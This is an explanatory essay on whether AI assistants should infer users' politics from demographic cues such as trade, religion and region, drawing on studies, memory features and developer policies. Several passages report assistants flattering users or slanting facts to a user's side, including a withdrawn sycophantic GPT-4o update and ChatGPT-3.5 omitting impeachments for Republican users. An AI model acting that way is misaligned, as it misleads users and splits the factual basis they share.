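# How far AI assistants should infer a user's politics from demographic cues

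## What it means for an assistant to infer a user's politics

Over many conversations, AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pick up facts about their users, including age, job, religion and home town. These facts correlate, some more loosely than others, with how people vote. Political inference means using them to estimate a party, vote or ideology that the user has not stated. People who agree on whether an assistant should make this estimate can still disagree about how it may use it.

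Suppose a user mentions, while asking about other things, that they are Catholic, work as an electrician and live in a small town in Ohio. The user then asks whether the tariffs have helped the country. These details don't settle how the user votes, though many readers will already have a guess. This is an ordinary question. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 people in five states, including Ohio, ask their own ChatGPT accounts a close variant of it just before the November 2026 midterm elections.

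### Estimating, storing and adapting

When people say that an assistant has guessed someone's politics, they may mean any of four things. The assistant may form an estimate, as when the words "Catholic", "electrician" and "Ohio" lead the model internally to treat one party as more likely than the other. It may store that estimate and start from it when the user asks about abortion a month later. It may adapt the form of its answer, using a tradesman's vocabulary or an example from a building site. It may also adapt the substance, changing which facts about tariffs it includes, which ones it gives the most space, and what advice it offers.

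An assistant can estimate a user's politics, store information about the user, or adapt an answer to the user without doing all three. It can form an estimate without changing its answer. It can store "electrician, small town in Ohio" without a political label, but a model that later reads the note can infer the label from it, so a ban on storing political estimates does not by itself prevent their use. It can also adapt an answer to the electrician without estimating their politics, for example by mentioning the price of copper wire, which electricians buy regardless of how they vote.

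The line between form and substance is the hardest of these to draw. A rough test is whether a reader of the electrician's answer would come away with different beliefs about what the tariffs did than a reader of the answer for an unknown asker. If the answer for an unknown asker reports gains for some factories and higher prices for buyers, an electrician's answer that reports both but uses copper wire to illustrate the higher prices differs only in form, while one that omits the higher prices differs in substance. The test is imprecise because a vivid example can influence a reader more than a dry figure, so the choice of examples can tilt an answer even when it includes every fact.

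The acts also differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. A user can read a stored note if the product displays it, and can compare two answers. An estimate is not directly visible, so a researcher has to ask the model for its guess, examine the model's internal representations, or infer the estimate from differences between the answers different users get.

### What the estimate can rest on

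A demographic cue is information about a user's social position that states no political view: age, sex, race, religion, class, education, region, or a name that suggests one of these. The electrician's trade, church and town are all demographic cues. The content and style of a user's writing are a different kind of evidence. For example, asking whether the tariffs have "finally" helped is some evidence of a user's politics, as is a history of questions that are all about deer rifles. Stated politics is a party, vote or opinion the user has told the assistant, as in "I voted Republican in 2024".

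Studies of "inferred political orientation" use different kinds of evidence, and results from one kind do not necessarily apply to another. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT two invented users, each defined by opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. ChatGPT's answers to eight other questions still aligned with the party that each set of opinions suggests. ChatGPT inferred the party, but it did so from stated political opinions. A user who says that abortion should be illegal reveals much more about their politics than one who says "I'm Catholic", and the experiment did not test how ChatGPT would respond to the second remark alone.

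### How cues reach the assistant

The most obvious source of information about a user is the current conversation. The electrician may ask about a breaker panel and, ten minutes later, about tariffs, and the model works from the whole exchange. A second source is custom instructions, which the user writes in the settings and the product applies to every conversation. A third is the account itself. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even when memory is off. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes something narrower, in which ChatGPT may use the account name when it is relevant and the user has switched on reference to past chats. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a model can see a name without using it, but a user cannot easily tell.

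Memory, the feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, matters most for the Ohio example, because it lets a remark about Mass in March affect the answer to a question about tariffs in November. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory wrote short notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version builds on that process and keeps revising a general picture of the user. OpenAI lists "implicit preferences" among the things this version should pick up, and gives living near San Francisco as an example. Using that information to suggest nearby restaurants is harmless enough, but a home region is also a demographic cue.

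ChatGPT's users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a personalised answer. OpenAI says the summary may omit details and the sources may not show every factor behind a response. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. The electrician could check whether ChatGPT has a note about the parish, but it would be harder to establish whether the parish affected the answer on tariffs.

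Anthropic limits what Claude stores about a user according to subject. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics as the user chats, and that memory is on by default for individual plans. Memory covers the user's role and the people and places in the user's life, but by default it excludes health, race, religious beliefs, politics and similar matters. A user can opt in to those, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. Under the default settings, Claude would store the trade and the Ohio town but leave out the Catholicism.

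Google's stated rule bears on inference more directly. Gemini remembers details from past chats, under a setting that Google introduced as on by default. A further feature, Personal Intelligence, lets it draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user connects them; as of March 2026 Google offered this only to paying adult subscribers in the United States. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, writes that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". That covers the forming of an estimate and not merely its storage, though health is the only example given and politics goes unmentioned. Woodward also describes how such assumptions fail. Hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to conclude that the user loves golf, when the user in fact loves a son who plays it. Weekly emails from a parish could mislead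 in the same way. (Microsoft's Copilot saves preferences too, and Microsoft has it display a notice when it does.)

Users appear to request very few of the memories ChatGPT stores about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their own data under EU law and donated it. The data included 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A word search will miss requests in unusual phrasing, so 4% may be a little low, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share in a larger set, where 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a user's command.

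Dash and colleagues found "personal data" in 28% of entries, using a broad term from EU law that includes a person's name. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) incorrectly presents that 28% as sensitive data. Special category data, the narrower class that includes health, religion and political opinions, appeared in 7% of entries. Still, 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and health was the most common subject. Another model, GPT-4o, assigned all these labels. It agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries, so the figures are approximate.

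Ordinary personal data may matter more for political inference than the special category. About 40% of the entries with personal data recorded demographic cues, meaning some aspect of economic, social or cultural identity. Most entries stayed close to what users had written. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the entry read "User likes Nirvana". Inferring a taste from a request is a small step and probably correct, but inferring a user's party from their parish would be the same kind of step.

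### Being right about a group and wrong about a person

A base rate is the share of a population, or of a group within it, that holds a given view. As an invented example, suppose the base rate of Republican voting is 50% in the country and 65% among voters who fit the electrician's description, and everyone else votes Democratic. An assistant that guesses "Republican" for every voter in that group would be right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin flip.

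This kind of accuracy means little until it is compared with the accuracy of guessing without any cues. If the country as a whole leaned 60 to 40 Republican, a rule that ignored every cue and guessed "Republican" for everyone would also get 65 of these 100 people right. Knowing their trade, church and town would then not have made the guesses more accurate.

Researchers also insist on out-of-sample accuracy, the share of people a rule classifies correctly among those not used to build it. A rule built from twenty voters, including one Catholic electrician from Ohio who votes Democratic, may predict that all such people vote Democratic. It will classify all twenty correctly, but only 35 of the next hundred electricians.

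Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant guesses 100 users' politics and gets 65 right, it is well calibrated if it stated 65% confidence in each guess. Had it stated 95%, it would be poorly calibrated, although its accuracy would be the same.

That inflated 95% is one form of stereotyping, because it treats a group tendency as stronger than it is. An assistant can also stereotype when its estimate is accurate. It may correctly estimate a 65% chance that the user is a Republican and then answer as though this were certain. That answer would assume the wrong politics for 35 of the 100 electricians.

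Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. If the electrician writes "the tariffs saved this town, didn't they?" and gets a rosier account than a neutral asker would, that is the familiar kind, which requires no demographic guess. If the electrician gets the rosier account after mentioning only a parish, a trade and a town, the sycophancy is identity-only. CJR describes research on "perspective sycophancy", in which chatbots mirrored users' values and political beliefs back to them. That term covers both kinds, but they are worth distinguishing because only the identity-only kind depends on a guess about a person who has expressed no view.

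### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, and the Center for Information Technology Policy says the figure depends on how the question is asked. In the Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. The 40% figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

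Other polls suggest why the gap is so wide. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey in which 15% of registered voters, a group already likelier to care, said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), which covered politics in general and actual use rather than intentions, about 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so roughly 44% do so at least occasionally. The number rises when a question covers a broader subject and counts less frequent use, and the 40% figure seems to come from a broad question.

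Few people ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, gives Pew's breakdown of the 8%: 76% had looked up candidates' positions, 71% had checked claims they came across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, had wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. But the electrician asked about tariffs without mentioning an election, so a survey question about election information could miss that conversation. Broader chatbot use may be a better guide to how often such questions come up. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults got news from chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information.

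## The case for adapting answers to a user's likely politics

When the electrician asks about tariffs, the assistant already knows their trade, church and town. People who favour adapting think it should use this information, and their view has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the user's likely politics may shape the substance of an answer. If the electrician is probably a Republican, the assistant can open with factory jobs before discussing consumer prices, and its advice on choosing a school can assume that religion and discipline matter to the family. In the weaker version, the guess may affect only the form of the answer, and the electrician gets the same facts as anyone else.

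Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues make much the same distinction in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). In value personalisation, a model adapts to the user's ideology or values. In preference personalisation, it adapts its style, such as length and formality, and in knowledge personalisation, it retains facts about the user. Kirk and colleagues see benefits in all three, which puts them close to the stronger view, although they want governments and companies to set limits on personalisation. Much of the other support comes from work in linguistics and political psychology on conversations between people.

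### People adjust to whoever is listening

One argument starts from ordinary talk:

1. Competent speakers adjust to the person they are addressing.
2. An assistant should meet the standards of competent speech.
3. So an assistant should adjust to its user, and one that refuses communicates badly.

There is good evidence for premise 1. In *Language style as audience design*, the linguist Allan Bell (1984) reviewed two decades of research on why the same person speaks differently on different occasions. He argued that speakers are mostly responding to their audience. One of his examples was a travel agency assistant whom another researcher, Coupland, had recorded talking to clients of every social class. Bell calculated that with clients of a lower class than her own, she moved on average about 55% of the way from her usual speech towards theirs. With higher-class clients, her shifts were slight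 and inconsistent.

Bell thought that speakers might react to a listener's personal characteristics, to the listener's general way of speaking, or to particular features of it. Reacting to personal characteristics is like guessing from demographic cues, while the other two are responses to what the listener has actually said. An experiment by Beebe, which Bell describes, separates the first from the other two. Thai speakers talked to two native speakers of standard Thai who were socially alike, except that one was ethnically Chinese. The subjects used more Chinese-influenced vowels with that person, which made their speech less like their listener's.

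So people do adapt based on a demographic guess, as premise 1 requires if it is to support political inference. But in this case the guess made them worse at matching their listener, which is hard to call competent speech. Bell also cites findings that listeners can find too much adaptation patronising or ingratiating, and an assistant would risk that if it answered the electrician in building-site slang.

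Bell mostly documents changes in form, such as pronunciation, pronouns and politeness. The travel assistant presumably quoted everyone the same fares. Audience design therefore supports the weaker view, and it is a better argument for matching how a user writes than for guessing their politics from their trade or parish.

### An average answer has an outlook too

A more ambitious argument denies that leaving the answer alone is neutral. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats human disagreement as noise. The argument then runs:

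1. Training pulls an assistant's default answers towards the average preference of its raters.
2. People's values differ, so those answers suit some users better than others.
3. Giving everyone the default therefore favours the users it suits.
4. So the assistant should adapt to the users it does not suit.

The average may also come from very few people. Kirk and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that a model trained on such feedback is already personalised to people most of whom will never use it.

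There is evidence of a political tilt as well. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with US opinion polls. Models that had learned only from internet text came closest to the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. These models are long out of date, but steps 1 to 3 need only some tilt in some direction. (Later work on the "default asker", the person a model presumes when the prompt says nothing about the user, points the same way.)

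Step 4 does not follow, because adapting to the user is only one way to correct a tilt. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as some population does. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective. Only the last kind adapts to the individual. If the default answer on tariffs neglects the concerns of people in small-town Ohio, an answer that sets out all the main positions would fix that for the electrician and everyone else, without the assistant having to guess anyone's politics.

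Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to Overton pluralism, in which a model presents every reasonable answer. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, a poor choice produces false balance, and the format needs a long answer. An assistant can't present every position to a user who wants two sentences or help writing a letter to a senator, so the case for steering the answer toward one perspective is stronger in those cases.

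Even so, a model needs a source for the perspective it adopts. Sorensen and colleagues define a steerable model as one that receives a question and an attribute and gives an answer faithful to the attribute, but their definition doesn't specify whether the user supplies the attribute or the system guesses it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism more specifically, as conditioning on "explicit user attributes", and connects it with the user's sovereignty. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, but the personalisation it describes targets a particular user's values, which a group average may miss.

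Kirk and colleagues define personalisation as learning from an individual's own feedback. They list demographic assumptions among its risks, since a system with little data on one user may rely on data from similar users and so categorise people without their consent. They also note with approval that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow a rule against making assumptions about the user. The strongest advocates of adapting answers mostly have in mind a user who has told the system something.

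The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies room for "group-conditioned" Overton pluralism, which may offer a compromise. For the electrician, this would presumably mean showing how Catholics, or people in the building trades, disagree among themselves about tariffs. The assistant would use the cue without assuming that it determines what the electrician thinks. But it would still have to choose which of the electrician's groups matters, and a Catholic who thinks about trade policy purely as an electrician might find it odd to be shown the range of Catholic views.

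The usual objection to personalised values is that they produce echo chambers, a risk that *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists alongside unequal access. Kirk and colleagues share the worry but reply, fairly, that someone who asks for help planning a wedding may want the assistant to start from their own culture's weddings and still want a balanced account of the alternatives. This argument works well for weddings but gives less support to the stronger view on tariffs, where balance depends on which considerations the assistant selects and how it orders them.

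### Arguments in the listener's own terms

Moral reframing means arguing for a position that someone would normally reject by appealing to values they hold. Feinberg and Willer review the research in *Moral reframing* (2019), starting from survey findings that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight than liberals do on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Someone arguing for same-sex marriage might therefore tell conservatives that gay Americans are proud patriots, rather than appeal to equal rights. In one of Feinberg and Willer's own experiments, conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws after an argument about filth and contamination than after one about harm.

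The argument for adapting is that an assistant that knows a user's likely party can explain things better, because people understand a case better when it connects with their values, and values differ by party. This deserves to be taken seriously because it is nearly the opposite of a case for flattery: the assistant would still raise the points a user least wants to hear. For example, it could explain those points about tariffs to a likely Republican in terms of loyalty to American families who face higher prices.

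However, most of these studies measured persuasion. Feinberg and Willer do cite one, by Kidwell and colleagues, in which conservatives' greater willingness to act on the environment was associated with finding the reframed message clear and relatable. This is some evidence that reframing improves understanding. But an assistant answering a question about tariffs isn't supposed to move the user towards either side, so a technique's persuasiveness is a doubtful reason to use it.

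The persuasive effect has also held up poorly in recent tests. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a team that included Feinberg and Willer, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and their persuasiveness varied little between the parties. Voit and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an earlier study of patriotic appeals for conservation, and found that conservative framing did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 US adults, matching a climate message to a person's moral values had no detectable benefit, but people rated mismatched messages as less effective.

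The most telling result on political inference comes from three experiments with 3,455 people, reported in *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). The experiments compared messages tailored to each participant's actual top moral value with messages tailored to a presumed one. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Tailoring to the actual value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but presuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An assistant that knew a user's party for certain could therefore still get their values wrong.

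*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports a field experiment in which 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides and campaigns for abortion, spoke to 1,034 voters. Because it is hard to predict which values matter to whom, the canvassers listened for each voter's values first and then tailored the appeal. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. A chatbot can also listen for a user's values first, without guessing them from demographics.

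Reframing may have a side effect even when it fits the user's politics. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports, from three studies with US adults, that moral arguments can make people see an issue in more moral terms and so become less willing to compromise. Nonmoral arguments also persuaded people, but made their attitudes less moralised. A plain account of how the tariffs affected prices and jobs would be a nonmoral argument, and it would be the same for every user.

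### When a guess is worth making

The remaining argument is that an assistant may estimate a user's politics from weak evidence such as their trade, church and region. Everybody reasons from incomplete evidence, and a doctor or shop assistant who refused to would be useless. A correct estimate also spares the user a tedious explanation. Kirk and colleagues make the more general point that a personalised model should need fewer prompts to find out what someone wants.

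As a defence of estimating, this seems right. Acting on the estimate is another matter, because it depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is correct, *g* the gain from an answer that fits the user, and *l* the loss from one that fits somebody else, both measured against an unadapted answer. Acting on the guess pays on average only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*.

With the invented 65% for voters like the electrician, adapting is worthwhile only if a wrong guess loses less than about 1.9 times what a right guess gains. Using copper wire as an example might meet that condition, since little is lost if the electrician doesn't care about it. Leaving out the higher prices probably would not. If *Green and Good?* is right that a match gains nothing and a mismatch does harm, no uncertain guess is worth acting on, at least for moral framing.

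The assistant can also ask. If the answer then fits, asking is better than guessing whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × (*g* + *l*), where *c* is the user's time and irritation at being asked, *p* is the chance that a guess is right, *g* is the gain from an answer that fits, and *l* is the loss from one that doesn't. If guesses are right 65% of the time and the gain and loss are equal, guessing is better only when *c* is more than 70% of *g*. Some people would dislike being asked about their politics that much, but the assistant can ask whether they care more about local jobs or about prices instead of asking how they vote.

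Some of the effort can be saved without estimating the user's politics. Kirk and colleagues give the example of legal advice based on where the user lives. An assistant can use the electrician's location to give Ohio's voter registration deadline, which is the same for both parties.

### Whether a model can speak for a group

The stronger view also depends on models being able to represent what a group thinks. Santurkar and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this ability, which they called steerability. They prompted models to answer 500 contentious poll questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Asian Americans. They specified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to play the part.

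The score measures how closely the model's spread of answers matches the group's, from 0 to 1, and near misses lower it less than distant ones. If everyone in a group says that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

Most models moved only modestly closer to a group's opinions when prompted, even though the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question. All groups tended to gain by a similar amount, so the models still represented some much better than others. Santurkar, in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), said that models "should be more closely aligned" with group opinion. However, the paper warns that steerability could worsen polarisation and that developers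 should not simply maximise the scores.

The modest gains of 2023 are a poor guide to current systems because developers now have better tools. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists methods that adapt a model to a group's or a person's preferences from very little context. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still lists sampling, uncertainty, aggregation and generalisation among the persistent challenges. Even a perfect score would not support the stronger view, because it would only show that the model had described the electrician's group accurately, and the electrician may not share the group's views.

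The weaker view calls for adapting only the form of an answer, but a model may also change the facts it includes. Lazovich (2023), in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, told ChatGPT-3.5 only that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to describe politicians and news outlets, 100 times for each combination, without requesting tailored answers. The descriptions were generally warmer towards the user's own side, and some left out facts that others included. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, omitted his impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, mentioned them. Lazovich chose these two as extremes, so they don't show how often facts were omitted, and the model was told the user's politics rather than having to guess. Still, a company that allowed its assistant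 to adapt only form would have to check that the facts stayed the same.

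## The case for not guessing

People who object to guessing disagree about whether an assistant may use a party the user has named. The disagreement doesn't matter while the Ohio electrician has mentioned only a parish, a trade and a town, because both sides want the assistant to answer the tariff question without guessing how the electrician votes. It matters once the electrician adds "I voted Republican in 2024". On the equal-answer view, the electrician should still get the same political answer as everyone else, while on the stated-politics-only view the assistant may use the remark where it is relevant. If a task depends on politics the user hasn't stated, the assistant should ask.

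People who want answers to follow a user's likely politics would base the substance of an answer on the question, the user's stated politics, and demographic cues. Under the stated-politics-only view, the assistant would ignore the cues, and under the equal-answer view it would ignore stated politics as well. Both views still allow it to use demographic cues for reasons unconnected with party, such as looking up a registration deadline for a user in Ohio.

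### One answer for everyone

Suppose the electrician has a sister who teaches in Columbus and votes Democratic, and both ask the assistant whether the tariffs have helped the country. If he hears mostly about factories and she hears mostly about prices, they will disagree about what happened without knowing that the assistant gave them different accounts. If they hear the same account, they can still disagree about whether the factories were worth the higher prices, but they will be arguing about the same facts. An assistant that shades the truth for each listener misleads far more people than a friend who does the same, because it talks to a large part of the electorate.

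Another worry is flattery. An adviser is most useful when the news is unwelcome, and a user's stated party is good evidence of what news the user won't welcome. Stated politics are more dangerous than a guess in this respect, because they make accurate flattery easier. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and soon withdrew it. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andy Hall takes the episode as a warning that a model which infers what users want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them.

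The equal-answer view also has a good objection to its rival, which is that Republicans are a group, just as Catholics are. Someone who says "I voted Republican" has not said anything about tariffs, so an assistant that infers the electrician's opinion of tariffs from that vote is still reasoning from a base rate, though probably a more informative one. The experiments on moral reframing showed how this can go wrong, since most liberals and most conservatives in them had the same top value.

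A rule that everyone gets the same answer is also easier to check. If a Republican and a Democrat ask the same question and get different facts, the assistant has broken it, and nobody has to decide whether the difference was relevant.

Under this view, an assistant can vary its wording between users, but it must give them the same facts and considerations with the same weight. The electrician can still ask for the best conservative case for tariffs. That is a different question, and the sister would get the same reply if she asked it.

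### Using only what the user has said

The stated-politics-only view rests on who decided that the assistant should know. A user who names a party has chosen to reveal it, can correct it later, and has some idea why an answer changed. The electrician who mentioned Mass while asking about something else made no such choice. (Whether a correct guess would wrong the electrician is a separate moral question.)

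Hall holds a version of this view, in which political intent is "something users declare, not something the model guesses". To try it out, Hall built a web app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. Hall also sketched how a chatbot might do this. It could invite the user to see a partisan analysis after each political answer, show two perspectives side by side, or have users pick a perspective before they start. Hall sees problems with all of them: users may ignore the invitation, two answers at once may frustrate them, and choosing in advance is cumbersome when most conversations aren't political. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes its own models.)

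Hall was responding to Trump administration guidance that developers should not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Deliberately tilting an answer to fit an unspoken guess about the user's politics would seem to fail both conditions. But Hall reads the guidance as encouraging models to infer what users want, and therefore argues for a visible choice.

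In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They sometimes added a line about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The study treats both lines as demographic, although the first states the user's politics. All the models were sensitive to such lines to some degree, and the researchers saw a trade-off between responding to users and staying neutral.

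Cen was more definite in an email to a reporter, suggesting that developers "start with a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation shape what follows (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). "There is value in allowing for frictions and slowing things down," Cen wrote. This is closer to using only the politics a user states than to giving everyone equal answers, because the later replies depend on what the user says. The suggestion is advice rather than a finding, since the study measured models' answers and not what voters learned from them.

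### What the electrician would hear

The two views hardly differ on the tariff question. Under either, the assistant might say, "Some protected factories have gained, and buyers have paid higher prices. Whether that has helped the country depends partly on how much weight you give to each." This answer should not change if the user mentions having voted Republican, because the vote has no bearing on what happened to factories or prices.

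The two views differ more if the electrician asks for help choosing a Senate candidate. Under the equal-answer view, the assistant compares the candidates on the same issues for every voter and leaves the choice to the electrician. Under the stated-politics-only view, it could say, "You mentioned voting Republican in 2024. If you want to start from there, these are the issues on which this year's Republican candidate disagrees with the party." If the electrician had never mentioned a party, the assistant would ask which issues matter most to them in this race. Under both views, the assistant would not treat the electrician's going to Mass as a reason to put abortion first.

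The copper wire example is harder. An electrician may reasonably want to know how tariffs affect the price of copper, and an assistant can explain this without considering party. But the electrician then gets a different answer from a nurse, and an outsider who compares the two can't be sure whether the assistant was responding to the user's trade or to a guess about how they vote. A strict equal-answer rule avoids this problem by leaving copper out unless the user asks about it, but this makes the answer somewhat less useful.

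### What OpenAI commits to

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On contested topics, the model should by default describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". It should not change its stance solely to agree with a user who has stated an opinion.

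The Spec also limits how far a user's identity may alter this default. Contextual cues and user history can override a guideline, such as one about style, even if the user asks for nothing. Objectivity is a stronger kind of default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. Under the Spec's October 2025 edition, personalisation in OpenAI's consumer products should never override anything stronger than a guideline.

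In the electrician's case, these rules come close to the equal-answer view. ChatGPT should follow an explicit instruction, such as "Answer as a conservative would." But the statement "I voted Republican" is not an instruction, so it should not change the balance of the answer, and a mention of the parish gives even less reason to change it. The rules therefore cover demographic guesses indirectly, by limiting how a guess may affect an answer, but they do not ban ChatGPT from making one.

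Some of the Spec's examples are closer to demographic guessing. In one, a user asks what questions to ask "my nurse", and the model breaks the rules by calling the nurse "her". OpenAI rejects inferring the nurse's sex from the job as an unnecessary assumption, though the inference is about a third person rather than the user.

In another, less reassuring example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who leans towards one candidate and cares about AI policy asks the model to change his mind. In the approved reply, the model declines to tailor its persuasion to him, but it offers general arguments for the other candidate and points to matters that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters". He volunteered those details and asked to hear the other side, so this is milder than a guess from a stored note. Even so, his family circumstances influenced which topics he hears about, and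 the choice of topics is part of the substance of an answer.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. The same evidence could suggest which party someone supports, which makes the objectivity default more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide. The Spec remains a statement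 of intentions, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

OpenAI's political bias evaluation, from October 2025, tests only how a model reacts to views the user has expressed. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that it checks whether a model voices political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic from one side. The article objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". According to Briefly's summary of the same article, the evaluation uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each topic that are worded with different political slants, including emotionally provocative ones. To test for demographic guessing, OpenAI would have to keep the wording fixed and vary the person asking the question.

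In March 2026 OpenAI added a broader suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. The suite covers as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a model follows any particular rule.

### What Anthropic and Google commit to

Anthropic's main commitment concerns how Claude treats opposing views. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and rigour, and repeats the point in the instructions that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic traces this principle to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. The company publicised its work on even-handedness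 in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that one trait Anthropic rewards in training is answering so that someone "could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This trait concerns users guessing Claude's politics and doesn't address whether Claude guesses theirs.

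Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation tests how a model treats different opinions, not different people. It gives the model prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether the replies are equally consistent, thoughtful and impartial. A model that defends one position at length and its opposite in a single sentence scores badly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The Claude results are encouraging, but a model could score well and still describe tariffs more favorably to Catholics than to atheists. Claude's default of leaving religion and politics out of memory does more to prevent guesses about a user's politics, although it doesn't affect what a user mentions in the current conversation.

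Of the three companies, only Google addresses guessing itself. It aims for Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data, but it doesn't say whether that includes politics.

### The cost of asking

Asking someone about their politics can be more intrusive than quietly guessing, and people who want a quick answer may resent the delay. Hall concedes that having to choose a perspective is annoying. But the assistant often doesn't need to ask about politics. If the electrician wants a letter to a senator about tariffs, the assistant can ask what the letter should argue for, as any human helper would have to.

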